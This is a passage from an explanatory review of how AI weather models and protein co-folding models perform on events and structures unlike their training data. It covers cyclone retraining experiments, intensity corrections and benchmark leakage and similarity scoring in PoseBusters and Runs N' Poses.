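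Part of the physics-based ensemble's weakness is easy to correct. Wessel and colleagues adjusted IFS-ENS with a standard statistical method fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The share of records above every member's forecast fell to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. But the adjusted forecasts overestimated the probability of records, and their Brier score was only 14% better than the original IFS-ENS score. The comparison is also slightly out of date, since ECMWF moved its ensemble to a finer grid in 2023.

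### Agreement on wind, dispute over heat

The table compares the designs of the six studies and their main results for heat.

| Study | Forecasts | Main truth | Cases scored | Better on extreme heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivetti and Messori | Single, 2020 | ERA5 | Observed extremes, such as the top 5% | AI, marginally |
| Zhang and colleagues | Single, 2018 and 2020 | ERA5 for AI, HRES analysis for HRES | Observed records | HRES |
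| Biegert and colleagues, June | Single, 2020 | ERA5 | All, after recalibration | AI, especially GraphCast |
| Biegert and colleagues, October | Single, 2022 | HRES analysis | Depends on the score | Depends on the score |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Ensemble, 2022 | ERA5 | All | AI |
| Wessel and colleagues | Ensemble, 2022 | HRES analysis | All | AI |

The researchers who counted forecast records agree that single AI forecasts contain fewer of them than HRES does. The shortage can become very large at long lead times. In the rerun for 2020, FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while HRES forecast more than 4,400 at both lead times. The researchers also agree that HRES has smaller errors on the wind records that occur over land. AI ensembles with better overall scores can also do worse on the records that occur. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen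 and U-Cast beat IFS-ENS on record-wind scores that include every case, but their CRPS on the wind records that occurred was 31% and 27% worse.

The dispute is mainly about heat. For single forecasts, whether AI does better depends on how much weight false alarms get and which dataset is taken as the truth. The case for AI is stronger for ensembles because the station measurements also support it, but those measurements cover only one year and two AI models.

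It is also unclear whether AI models struggle to extrapolate. None of the six studies retrained a model without the relevant extremes, which would help settle the question. None scored record winds against station measurements either, although the AI models' errors look most serious for wind.

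## Tropical cyclones and rainfall unlike the training data

Researchers can test whether an AI model can forecast weather more extreme than any in its training data by removing the extremes from that data, retraining the model and testing it on the removed events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with tropical cyclones, called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" here is an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data.

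### A model that never saw a strong storm

Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an early weather model from the chip company NVIDIA, because outside researchers could train it with relatively little computing power. Each training run still took about a week on four GPUs. The experiment needed 25 runs, five for each of five sets of training data.

Cyclones with lower air pressure at their centre are generally stronger. For one training set, the researchers deleted every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which in ERA5 roughly marks a storm of Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale. This removed a quarter of the data for 1979–2015. A smaller training set could itself make a model worse, so they also trained a model on data that kept all the strong storms but had the same number of other snapshots deleted at random.

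They tested every version on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, roughly Category 5. More than 20 storms actually reached Category 5 in that period, but ERA5 underestimates cyclone intensity. Each version had five separately trained copies, and each copy forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states, for a total of 255 forecasts per storm.

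| Deleted from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Strengthened fairly realistically, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter of snapshots at random, none with strong storms | About the same |
| All snapshots with strong tropical storms | Barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Snapshots with strong storms in the western Pacific | In that basin, between the full version and the one with no strong storms |
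| Snapshots with strong storms in the North Atlantic | In that basin, between the full version and the one with no strong storms |

Hurricane Lee shows the size of the error. In September 2023, its winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day. In an article for *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues give Lee's pressure in ERA5 as 960 hPa. The full version forecast the intensification about a day late, but almost all of its forecasts reached pressures below 970 hPa. The version trained without strong storms never went below 980 hPa. All 255 of its forecasts had Lee weakening at first, so a forecaster could not have told from their spread that something was wrong.

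The other storms followed the same pattern. When the forecasts began a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the version trained without strong storms did reasonably well for about a day, and then its forecast storms strengthened much more slowly. When the forecasts began a day after that point, it predicted that the storm would weaken towards pressures in its training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

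The same version predicted the storms' tracks about as well as the full version did. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare. An evaluation based on tracks would therefore have missed the failure.

### Why other low-pressure storms did not help

The training data for the version trained without strong tropical storms still included many pressures below 988 hPa, from mid-latitude storms. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their centres can have very low pressure with only light winds. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour, and their strongest winds are close to the centre. Training on similarly low pressures in a different kind of storm was evidently not enough.

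Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts broke a basic physical rule. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a tropical cyclone nearly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a given pressure level, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number for the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the low pressure, and the right side is the outward push on air that circles the centre. The storms in ERA5 obey this rule. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts did not. But the full version broke the rule about as badly as the version without strong storms, so the violation cannot be the main reason why one succeeded and the other failed. Forcing a model to obey the rule might not help it with unseen storms either.

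The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect the failure to extend to newer models, which learn in much the same way, but did not test any. The test also required more extrapolation than a real record storm usually would, because a model trained on nothing above Category 2 had to forecast Category 5. The forecasts did reach about 8 hPa below the lowest tropical pressure in the training data, so the model may be able to extrapolate a little.

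### Why the global scores missed the gap

The version trained without strong storms did about as well as the full one on ordinary weather. Sun and colleagues compared the two on RMSE and on anomaly correlation, which measures how closely forecast departures from normal match the real ones. The scores were similar over the whole globe, over the tropics alone, and for Category 1 and 2 storms. A user choosing by these scores would have had no reason to avoid the version that forecast a moderate hurricane when the real one was catastrophic.

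Like heat records, cyclones make up too little of the data to have much effect on a global average. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's squared error at those points started at the global average and then doubled, its global RMSE would rise by only about 0.25%. Category 5 storms occupy only a small part of that area, so even a much larger error on them would barely change the global RMSE. In a scorecard comparing the model with and without the added error, random differences between training runs could determine which version wins many of the cells.

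In this case, the researchers knew about the gap because they had made it. Developers normally train on all the data they have, and they cannot know which future storms will be unlike any in that data.

### New to a place or new to the whole training set

Removing the strong storms of only one ocean basin from the training data harmed the forecasts much less. The versions trained this way still forecast that every test storm in that basin would strengthen, and in many of these forecasts the storm's central pressure fell well below 970 hPa. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there. It may have done worse on the others simply because it was trained on fewer strong storms, since about half of the strong storms are in the western Pacific.

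This success was not guaranteed. The inputs contain indirect information about location, such as latitude and terrain, so the model could have learned patterns in strong storms that applied only to one ocean.

Dubai's rainstorm of April 2024 is a similar real-world case. Some of the same researchers studied it, and GraphCast appears to have learned from similar storms elsewhere. They call this "translocation", to distinguish it from extrapolation from weaker storms in the same region. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list a retitled version of the study as due to appear in *Science Advances* in 2026. According to Messori and colleagues, it finds that both GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. In a press release that Smart Cities Dive (2026) carried, Hassanzadeh called the result encouraging and said the team had not expected it.

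| Test | New to the place? | New to the whole training set? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 storms, after deleting one basin's strong storms | Yes | No | Partial success |
| Dubai's rainfall in 2024 | Yes | No | GraphCast and AIFS succeeded; FuXi forecast too little rain |
| Category 5 storms, after deleting all strong tropical storms | Yes | Yes | Failure |

All three tests involve an event without precedent in its region, so a definition based on local history would put them in the same category. The University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth announced the Dubai result under the title *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. The evidence supports that title for events that are unprecedented in one region, but the cyclone experiment is evidence against it for events that are unprecedented everywhere.

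A local heat or wind record may be unprecedented in all of a model's training data or only at that location. A model could do badly on such a record because it cannot extrapolate, or because it failed to use what it had learned from a hotter or windier place. Sun and colleagues suggest looking for similar events worldwide before calling one outside a model's training data. Many AI models scale each variable by its global average and spread, not by local statistics.

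The Dubai evidence is also weaker because it doesn't include a retraining test like the one for cyclones. Messori and colleagues say only that translocation "may succeed" when good matches exist elsewhere.

For some kinds of extreme rain, forecasters can combine AI and physics-based models. Messori and colleagues describe a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, in which a detailed physics-based model of the region calculated the rain. When that model took the large-scale weather at its edges from Pangu-Weather instead of the American global model, its forecasts of where 400 millimetres of rain would fall stayed useful up to 8.5 days ahead instead of 3.

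### A 90% win rate on storm location

Chalumeau and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA tested three newer AI ensemble models on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. The models were GenCast, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, and the baseline was IFS-ENS. For each storm, they used one 15-day forecast from each model, started about 12 hours before the first wind measurement in the storm archive.

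To score location, they turned the storm positions in an ensemble's members into a smooth map of probability, and then looked up the value at the place where the storm really was. The score for one storm is

NLL = −(1/T) Σₜ log p̂ₜ(yₜ),

where p̂ₜ is the probability map at time t, yₜ the true position, and T the number of times. Lower is better. A difference of 0.7 between two models means that the better one gave the true position about twice the probability.

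| Model | Years | Storms scored | Storms on which it beat IFS-ENS | Typical probability at the true position, relative to IFS-ENS | Members that contained the storm (IFS-ENS in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | 2025 | 41 of 53 | about 90% | 2.5 times | 79% (66%) |
| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 41 of 53 | 78% | 1.7 times | 78% (66%) |
| GenCast, trained on ERA5 only | 2021–2023 | 106 of 125 | 68% | 1.2 times | 75% (72%) |
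| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 of 125 | 58% | 1.1 times | 74% (72%) |

FGN's 90% is also a win rate, but a more informative one than a scorecard's. Each comparison covers a whole storm, so calm weather cannot dilute the result, and the probability ratio shows that the typical margin was large. But the sample is only 41 storms. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 77% to 96%.

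Chalumeau and colleagues excluded 12 of the 53 storms in 2025 because they scored a storm only if at least ten members of every model contained it at five or more forecast times. This rule removes storms that one or more of the models mostly failed to predict, which arguably matter most to a forecaster. The filter cannot have created FGN's lead here, because FGN would still have won about 70% of the 53 storms even if it had lost on all 12 that were excluded.

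Ensemble members that do not predict the storm do not affect the location score, so an ensemble could score well even if few of its members predicted it. The detection rates in the last column are a partial check, and they also favour the AI models. But the test includes only cyclones that formed, so a model that predicted too many storms would have a high detection rate without being penalised for its false alarms, as in the forecaster's dilemma. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would need to include periods without cyclones.

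The advantage in 2025 extended to strong storms. IFS-ENS had the worst average location score in every hurricane category, although some categories contained few storms. In the earlier years, the ranking depended on the category. FourCastNet 3's location score worsened steadily from Category 1 to Category 5, while IFS-ENS did worst on Category 2 and better on the strongest storms. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite TCBench, a January 2026 benchmark covering different models and seasons, in which the American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested.

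### Storms in the right place but too weak

FGN and GenCast also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately than IFS-ENS in 2025. Chalumeau and colleagues measured position separately from strength by comparing the windiest tenth of each model's map with the windiest tenth of the HRES analysis, regardless of the actual speeds.

For roughly the first half of the 15-day forecasts, both AI models tended to underestimate peak winds relative to the HRES analysis, whereas the average error of IFS-ENS stayed within 10%. The AI models' storm strengths were closer to those in ERA5, which are too low, even though both models had received further training on HRES analyses. This could be left over from their original training, but the study cannot show that.

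Both AI ensembles also had too little spread. The winds in the HRES analysis too often fell outside the range of all 49 members, more often above it than below. IFS-ENS had too much spread. A narrow range of forecasts that are all too low is the more dangerous error for someone deciding whether a sea wall or a roof will hold.

Even a score limited to the area around the storm can hide errors in peak wind. In 2021–2023, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had almost the same CRPS over the whole globe, and GenCast had a clearly better CRPS near cyclones. Yet FourCastNet 3 had the smaller average error in peak wind for about the first six days of the forecast. The local CRPS combines seven measures of wind, pressure and height at every point in the region, and the peak wind occurs at only one of those points.

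An accurate track forecast is also a poor indicator of an accurate intensity forecast. Among members of the AI ensembles in 2025, the correlation between position error and peak wind error was only about 0.4.

The AI models did reproduce the link between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the HRES analysis. This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that FourCastNet broke a physical rule, because a rank correlation measures only whether storms with lower pressure tend to have stronger winds. It would stay the same if every wind speed were halved.

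### Operational forecasts and corrections for intensity

A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its centre, and the grid of a global model is too coarse to show that ring. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Mark DeMaria and others, which found that global models had very little skill at forecasting intensity, partly because the storms they forecast were much too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues summarise the same evaluation as showing that AI models forecast tracks competitively but greatly underestimated intensity.

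Google DeepMind's solution was WeatherNext Cyclones, a version of FGN that also learned from an archive of nearly 5,000 past storms. It predicts each storm's position, maximum wind and extent directly, so forecasters don't have to read the maximum wind off a coarse map. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were about as accurate as other models' two-day forecasts.

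That gain of a day applies to track and intensity separately, against different baselines. Alet and colleagues found a 27-hour lead over IFS-ENS on track, measured where the average error reaches 300 kilometres. The lead on intensity was 40 hours over HWRF, an American regional hurricane model, measured at an average error of 15 knots. HWRF has since been replaced by HAFS, which had larger intensity errors on average than WeatherNext Cyclones but won individual comparisons on intensity more often than on track.

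The intensity comparison with HAFS also sets an ensemble average against a single forecast, which favours the average. Alet and colleagues acknowledge this and note that forecasters use ensemble averages this way. WeatherNext Cyclones also beat IFS-ENS on scores for full probability forecasts, where this objection does not apply.

A more serious problem is that Alet and colleagues included a forecast in these comparisons only if every model predicted that the cyclone would exist, which is the US National Hurricane Center's usual practice. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee warned that this strongly favours "cautious" systems, which miss many storms but do well on the few they predict, and asked for each system's hit rate. The same referee had independently tested the model's live forecasts and found them better than those of existing models on intensity and rapid strengthening.

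Alet and colleagues also isolated the source of the improvement. Adding the storm archive to the training data barely changed the model's scores on ordinary weather. Predicting maximum wind directly, instead of inferring it from the weather map, consistently reduced the intensity error. WeatherNext Cyclones beats IFS-ENS in 99.2% of scorecard cells, but none of those cells measures a storm's maximum wind, so the scorecard doesn't show this improvement, just as the global scores didn't show FourCastNet's failure.

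The National Hurricane Center used the model during the 2025 season. Google DeepMind credits it with helping forecasters predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. One storm is little evidence of general skill, but because the forecast was live, the developers could not have adjusted the model to the outcome.

ECMWF is testing a simpler remedy that leaves its AIFS weather model unchanged and corrects the intensity forecasts afterwards. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* gives the example of Hurricane Fausto in the eastern Pacific in July 2026. The original AIFS forecasts underestimated the storm's strength, while the corrected ones closely followed its growth into a hurricane of up to Category 3. Many past storms have been that strong, so the example cannot show whether the correction would work for a cyclone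 stronger than any on record.

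## Protein structures unlike the training data

Sun and colleagues had to remove the strong storms from a weather model's training data and retrain it to find out how it handles storms unlike any it has seen. Researchers who test protein models can often avoid retraining. Most of the training structures come from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), so researchers can calculate how closely each test case resembles those structures and score familiar and unfamiliar cases separately.

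### From predicted poses to a success rate

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein. Biochemists call such a molecule a ligand, and they call its position and shape inside the protein its pose. A co-folding model takes the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure and predicts the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together. Older docking programs start from a known protein structure and search for the pose that scores best under an approximate formula for the physical forces.

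To score a prediction, evaluators line up the predicted pocket with the experimental one and calculate

RMSD = √( (1/N) Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|² ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the predicted and experimental positions of the ligand's atom i, and N is the number of atoms. The pose usually counts as correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å), which is slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The success rate is the share of test cases with a correct pose. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, call the 2 Å limit arbitrary but commonly used. A pose that is 2.1 Å off counts the same as one on the wrong side of the protein.

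The success rate also depends on which cases are in the test. In an invented example, model A is right on 90% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If a fifth of the test cases are unfamiliar, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. Model B is slightly worse than A on familiar cases but much better on unfamiliar ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar cases | 90% | 85% |
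| Success on unfamiliar cases | 30% | 50% |
| Success rate if a fifth of the cases are unfamiliar | 78% | 78% |
| Success rate if four fifths are unfamiliar | 42% | 57% |

The two models do about equally well on the first test, and model A would do better on a test with even fewer unfamiliar cases. But a company that works mostly on new kinds of drug would be much better off with model B.

### AlphaFold 3 on PoseBusters

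Buttenschoen and colleagues built the PoseBusters benchmark because an older test set overlapped with the training data. Of the older set's 85 complexes (proteins with their ligands), 47 were also in the collection that supplied training data for the AI docking models of the time. Such overlap, in which test cases are the same as training cases or very similar to them, is called leakage. PoseBusters contains only complexes released since 2021. DiffDock, an AI docking model, placed 72% of the ligands in the older set within 2 Å, but only 38% of those in PoseBusters.

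The benchmark also includes software that checks whether a pose is physically possible. For example, it rejects poses with stretched bonds or atoms that overlap the protein. Only 12% of DiffDock's poses were both within 2 Å and physically possible, compared with 55% for Gold and 58% for AutoDock Vina, two conventional docking programs.

Five months after the PoseBusters paper, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, reported that Google DeepMind's new co-folding model was far more accurate than docking programs on 428 complexes from the benchmark's first version. To keep these complexes out of the training data, they trained a separate version of AlphaFold 3 on structures released up to September 2019. It made 25 predictions for each complex, and they scored the one it ranked highest. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill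 (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, give AlphaFold 3's success rate on the benchmark's second version as about 81%. The docking program Vina reached about 60%, even though it was given the experimental protein structure and the pocket's location, which AlphaFold 3 had to predict.

A cutoff date keeps exact copies of the test cases out of the training data, but not close relatives, because laboratories often publish structures of one protein with a series of similar ligands over several years. Abramson and colleagues state that they did not remove proteins resembling those in the training data from the PoseBusters set. Buttenschoen and colleagues had already argued that a cutoff date is not enough. The AI docking models they tested did much worse on proteins whose sequences differed from those in training, while Gold and Vina did about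 equally well whether or not the sequences differed.

### Success by similarity in Runs N' Poses

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses that measures this resemblance for every test case. It contains 2,600 complexes with 3,047 ligands, all released between October 2021 and January 2025. They tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, whose training data all stop at the end of September 2021. Each model made 25 predictions per complex. A pose counted as correct only if it was within 2 Å and reproduced most of the distances between the ligand's atoms and the protein's. About 8% of all predictions met the 2 Å limit but failed the second requirement, usually because the model got the pocket wrong.

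Their similarity measure multiplies the overlap between the test ligand's pose and a training ligand's pose, in shape and chemical features, by the share of the test pocket that has a counterpart in the training pocket. If the poses overlap by 60% and the pockets by 80%, the similarity is 48 out of 100. Each test complex gets the score of its closest match in the training data.

For all four models, success rose with similarity to the training data. The trend held when the researchers used the known structure to pick the best of each model's 25 poses, and when they kept only one complex from each group of similar ones. Morehead and Cheng (2024) had found on a different benchmark that AlphaFold 3 struggled with new kinds of pose, although co-folding models generally did better than older methods.

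Figures from two later papers show how steeply AlphaFold 3's success rate falls on structures unlike its training data. *Pearl* (2025), which introduces a newer co-folding model, reports a rate of 74.4% over the whole benchmark. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports 28.9% in the lowest similarity band, from 0 to 20. The figures are not strictly comparable, because *Pearl* counts the best of five poses and the 2026 paper counts the pose with the highest confidence score.

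The lowest band has little influence on the overall rate. Polaris' version of *Runs N' Poses* for developers has 2,073 complexes. Only 76 of them (3.7%) have similarities below 20, and 71% have similarities above 50. A model that failed on every complex in the lowest band but matched AlphaFold 3 on everything else would score about one percentage point lower overall.

PoseBusters has an even larger share of familiar cases. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of its complexes have a similarity above 50 to the training data. On that mix, model A in the example above would score 82%, close to AlphaFold 3's actual 81%. AlphaFold 3 may not have model A's weakness, but its score is not enough to rule it out. The share of familiar cases may have been somewhat lower for the version that Abramson and colleagues tested, because its training data stopped two years earlier than the normal version's.

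### Are unfamiliar complexes simply harder?

A model that has memorised nothing can still do worse on unfamiliar complexes if those complexes are harder for every method. Škrinjar and colleagues checked this with Glide, a commercial docking program. Given the experimental protein structure and the location of the pocket, Glide did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the physics of the unfamiliar complexes is not unusually difficult.

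This doesn't make Glide the better choice in practice, because it used experimental structures, which aren't available before the experiment and already have the pocket in the right shape for the ligand. When Glide used AlphaFold 3's predicted protein instead, its success also fell as similarity fell.

The researchers also tried a method that mostly copies the most similar training complex, laying the new ligand over the old one and adjusting the result to avoid overlapping atoms. Judged by the 2 Å limit alone, copying came close to AlphaFold 3 on the most familiar complexes. It did worse under the stricter rule because the adjustments disturbed the ligand's distances to the protein. The researchers used the experimental structure to choose which complex to copy, which gave the method an advantage.

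The co-folding models had usually found the right pocket even when they failed. Even at similarities of 30 to 40, the test protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence with the protein in the closest training complex. The usual difficulty is a new pose in a familiar pocket, so excluding only familiar proteins from a benchmark would leave much of the leakage in place.

Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise poses. "Memorise" may be slightly too strong, since a model that adapts a known pose to a related ligand has learned something useful, but the models clearly depend on close examples. Many of the models' successes at low similarity involved ligands such as cofactors (helper molecules that many proteins use), which occur often in the training data with other proteins. Low-similarity results were worse without those ligands.

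More training data has not solved the problem so far. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was trained on structures up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 PDB entries. As a result, more of the test complexes resembled its training data, but Boltz-2 did not seem to do better than Boltz-1 on complexes that were equally unlike each model's training data.

### Binding sites that should no longer hold the ligand

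Masters and colleagues changed the protein instead of looking for unfamiliar ones. If a model has learned the forces that hold a ligand in place, it should predict a different position for the ligand when those forces disappear. The researchers tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom on CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is strongly negatively charged, and positively charged parts of CDK2's binding pocket help hold it in place.

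They replaced the 11 amino acids in contact with ATP in three ways. One version used only glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction. Another used only phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. The last replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. In a test on another protein, they left the pocket unchanged and added methyl groups to its ligand, glucose, making it larger and less able to form hydrogen bonds.

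They then ran physics simulations of the altered complexes to estimate how likely the ligand was to stay in the pocket.

| Change | Probability that the ligand stays, in simulation | Co-folding predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2 unchanged | 0.61 | All four models put ATP in the pocket |
| Pocket all glycine | 0.42 | All four kept roughly the same pose |
| Pocket all phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two kept ATP entirely in the pocket; the other two still favoured it |
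| Pocket of dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | ATP stayed in the original site, sometimes overlapping the protein |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 0.81 | Three models barely moved it; Chai-1 moved it out |
| Glucose with every site methylated | 0.00 | Boltz-1 kept it close to the original site; the others moved it out |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP often stayed in the pocket in the simulation too. The simulation is also imprecise, since ATP was outside even the unchanged pocket 39% of the time. The results for the filled and dissimilar pockets are much stronger evidence against them, because the ligand was never bound there in the simulation.

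The glucose test is less clear. Masters and colleagues credit Chai-1 with responding in the expected way when it moved the glucose after a single methyl group was added. But in their own simulation, that glucose was in the pocket 81% of the time, so the three models that left it there were probably right. Chai-1 may just be more sensitive to changes of any kind.

To find out how common the problem is, Masters and colleagues made the three kinds of pocket change in 285 complexes from a standard test set and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the poses it had predicted correctly stayed the same after each kind of change. Among predictions with confidence above 80 out of 100, 78% were within 2 Å of the experimental pose before the changes and 42% to 52% were afterwards. AlphaFold 3 therefore responds to some of the changes, but far less than it should.

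Memorization of particular complexes cannot fully explain this. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but three of the four models also kept the ligand in place in MEK1, whose complex with its ligand was not in the training data. Masters and colleagues also did not find that AlphaFold 3 ignored the changes more often for proteins with more training examples. They suggest that the models' input is part of the cause. Co-folding models use related proteins from a database as input, and changing a dozen amino acids in a protein does not change which related proteins the search finds.

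The test also requires co-folding models to indicate when a ligand does not bind, which they were not designed to do. They have to place the ligand somewhere. A low confidence score could indicate that the ligand does not bind, but AlphaFold 3 kept the old pose about as often when its confidence was high as when it was low.

### Proteins with two folds

*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier test of memorization that used 92 proteins that switch between two folded shapes. Both shapes of each protein were in the PDB before the last training of AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3's predecessor. Several versions of AlphaFold 2, along with AlphaFold 3, generated more than 280,000 structures. At least one method found both shapes for 32 of the 92 proteins (35%). AlphaFold 3 found both for only seven.

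They then generated about 280,000 more structures for seven proteins whose second shape was not in the training data. The models found the second shape for only one, the closest relative of a protein that probably was in the training data. This is weak evidence that the models do worse on unfamiliar proteins, because the 95% confidence interval for one success in seven runs from about 0.4% to 58%, which includes the 35% for familiar proteins. Five of the seven are also relatives of the same bacterial protein, RfaH, and for one of the other two, researchers have not shown that it switches shape at all.

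The protein RfaH provides better evidence that AlphaFold 2 memorized structures. One end of RfaH forms a bundle of helices when the rest of the protein is present but folds into a flat sheet on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of that end alone, without the related sequences it normally uses to infer a shape. All 25 predictions were helical bundles, the wrong structure for the isolated end. AlphaFold 2 had apparently linked the sequence to a structure from its training data.

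In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2025) followed up with a version of AlphaFold 2's network trained on fewer structures. As in the cyclone experiment, controlling the training data tests memory more directly. They concluded that some of AlphaFold 2's successes depended on its training set.

Most proteins do not switch folds, so these failures have little bearing on AlphaFold's accuracy for ordinary proteins. However, the January 2026 review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* finds that deep learning models still tend to predict a single dominant shape. This can matter in drug design if a drug binds to the protein's other shape.

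### Newer models on the least familiar complexes

Several developers now report how their models do in the lowest band of Runs N' Poses.

| Model | Success at similarities of 0–20 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* |
| Protenix | 21.1% | *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* |
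| OpenDDE | 15.6% | *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* |
| AlphaFold 3 | 23.3% | Isomorphic Labs |
| IsoDDE | 50% | Isomorphic Labs |

The first four rows cover the same 90 ligands, so each ligand counts for 1.1 percentage points and AlphaFold 3's rate has a margin of error of about nine points either way. ESMFold2 is therefore not clearly better than AlphaFold 3, which is two years older. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* also introduces an add-on called SoupFold, which raised OpenDDE to 24.4% and Protenix to 25.6%, both still below AlphaFold 3.

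IsoDDE, a model from the Google DeepMind spinoff Isomorphic Labs, is the exception. The drug discovery company announced in February 2026 that IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, took the percentages from the company's technical report and adds that the difference is statistically significant. But the company ran the test itself, and Scientific American reported that the company is keeping the model private and outside scientists can only guess how it works. Even if the result is right, IsoDDE still fails on half of these complexes.

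In the Polaris version of the benchmark, a gain of that size in the lowest band would raise the overall success rate by only about one point. Pearl's overall rate of 85.9% could likewise hide weak results on unfamiliar complexes. In *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, Walters broke down the results for Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3 by similarity to the training data, and found that all the methods still struggled with dissimilar complexes.

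Developers can also disagree about which test cases are free of leakage. *BioEmu2* (2026) removed 584 complexes from Runs N' Poses before scoring models by similarity. The PDB received these structures before the end of September 2021 but released them later. Whether they count as leakage depends on whether a developer selects training data by submission or release date.

Checks for physical errors can change the result even more. Goddard and Croll (2026) cite a chart in the IsoDDE report where AlphaFold 3's ligand success rate falls from 42% to 13% when poses with faulty bonds, overlapping atoms or mirror-image chemistry are excluded. In Runs N' Poses, by contrast, about 70% of correct poses passed the PoseBusters checks, and the share was similar for familiar and unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that steers predictions towards physically possible structures, fixed most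 of the faults but was no better at finding the right pose. A model can therefore produce physically possible structures and still depend on familiar examples.

### Confidence scores and familiar targets

A model that fails on unfamiliar complexes can still be useful if its confidence scores indicate which predictions are likely to be wrong. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's confidence scores tracked its accuracy well, though they did not exclude complexes that resembled the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues tested how well a confidence threshold separates correct poses from incorrect ones at each level of similarity to the training data, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect poses. Boltz-1's scores were right 70% to 90% of the time, and the other models' scores were right less than 75% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The scores were no less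 reliable for unfamiliar complexes.

However, the same score is less reliable where most predictions are wrong. Suppose a threshold on the score accepts 75% of correct poses and rejects 75% of incorrect ones. If 90% of the model's poses are correct, as they might be for familiar complexes, about 96% of the accepted poses will be correct. If only a quarter are correct, as in the lowest band, half of the accepted poses will be wrong.

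Confidence scores are also a poor way to choose among several poses of the same complex. On the 90 least familiar ligands, AlphaFold 3's most confident pose was correct 28.9% of the time, compared with 25.6% for its average pose. For Protenix and OpenDDE, the most confident pose was slightly worse than the average one. *Pyrite* (2026) found that the confidence scores of Boltz-2, Protenix and ESMFold2 were barely better than chance at ranking poses. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) instead proposes checking whether a model's 25 poses agree with one another. Low agreement could reveal unreliable predictions, but agreement would also be high if a model returned the same memorised pose every time, even if that pose was wrong.

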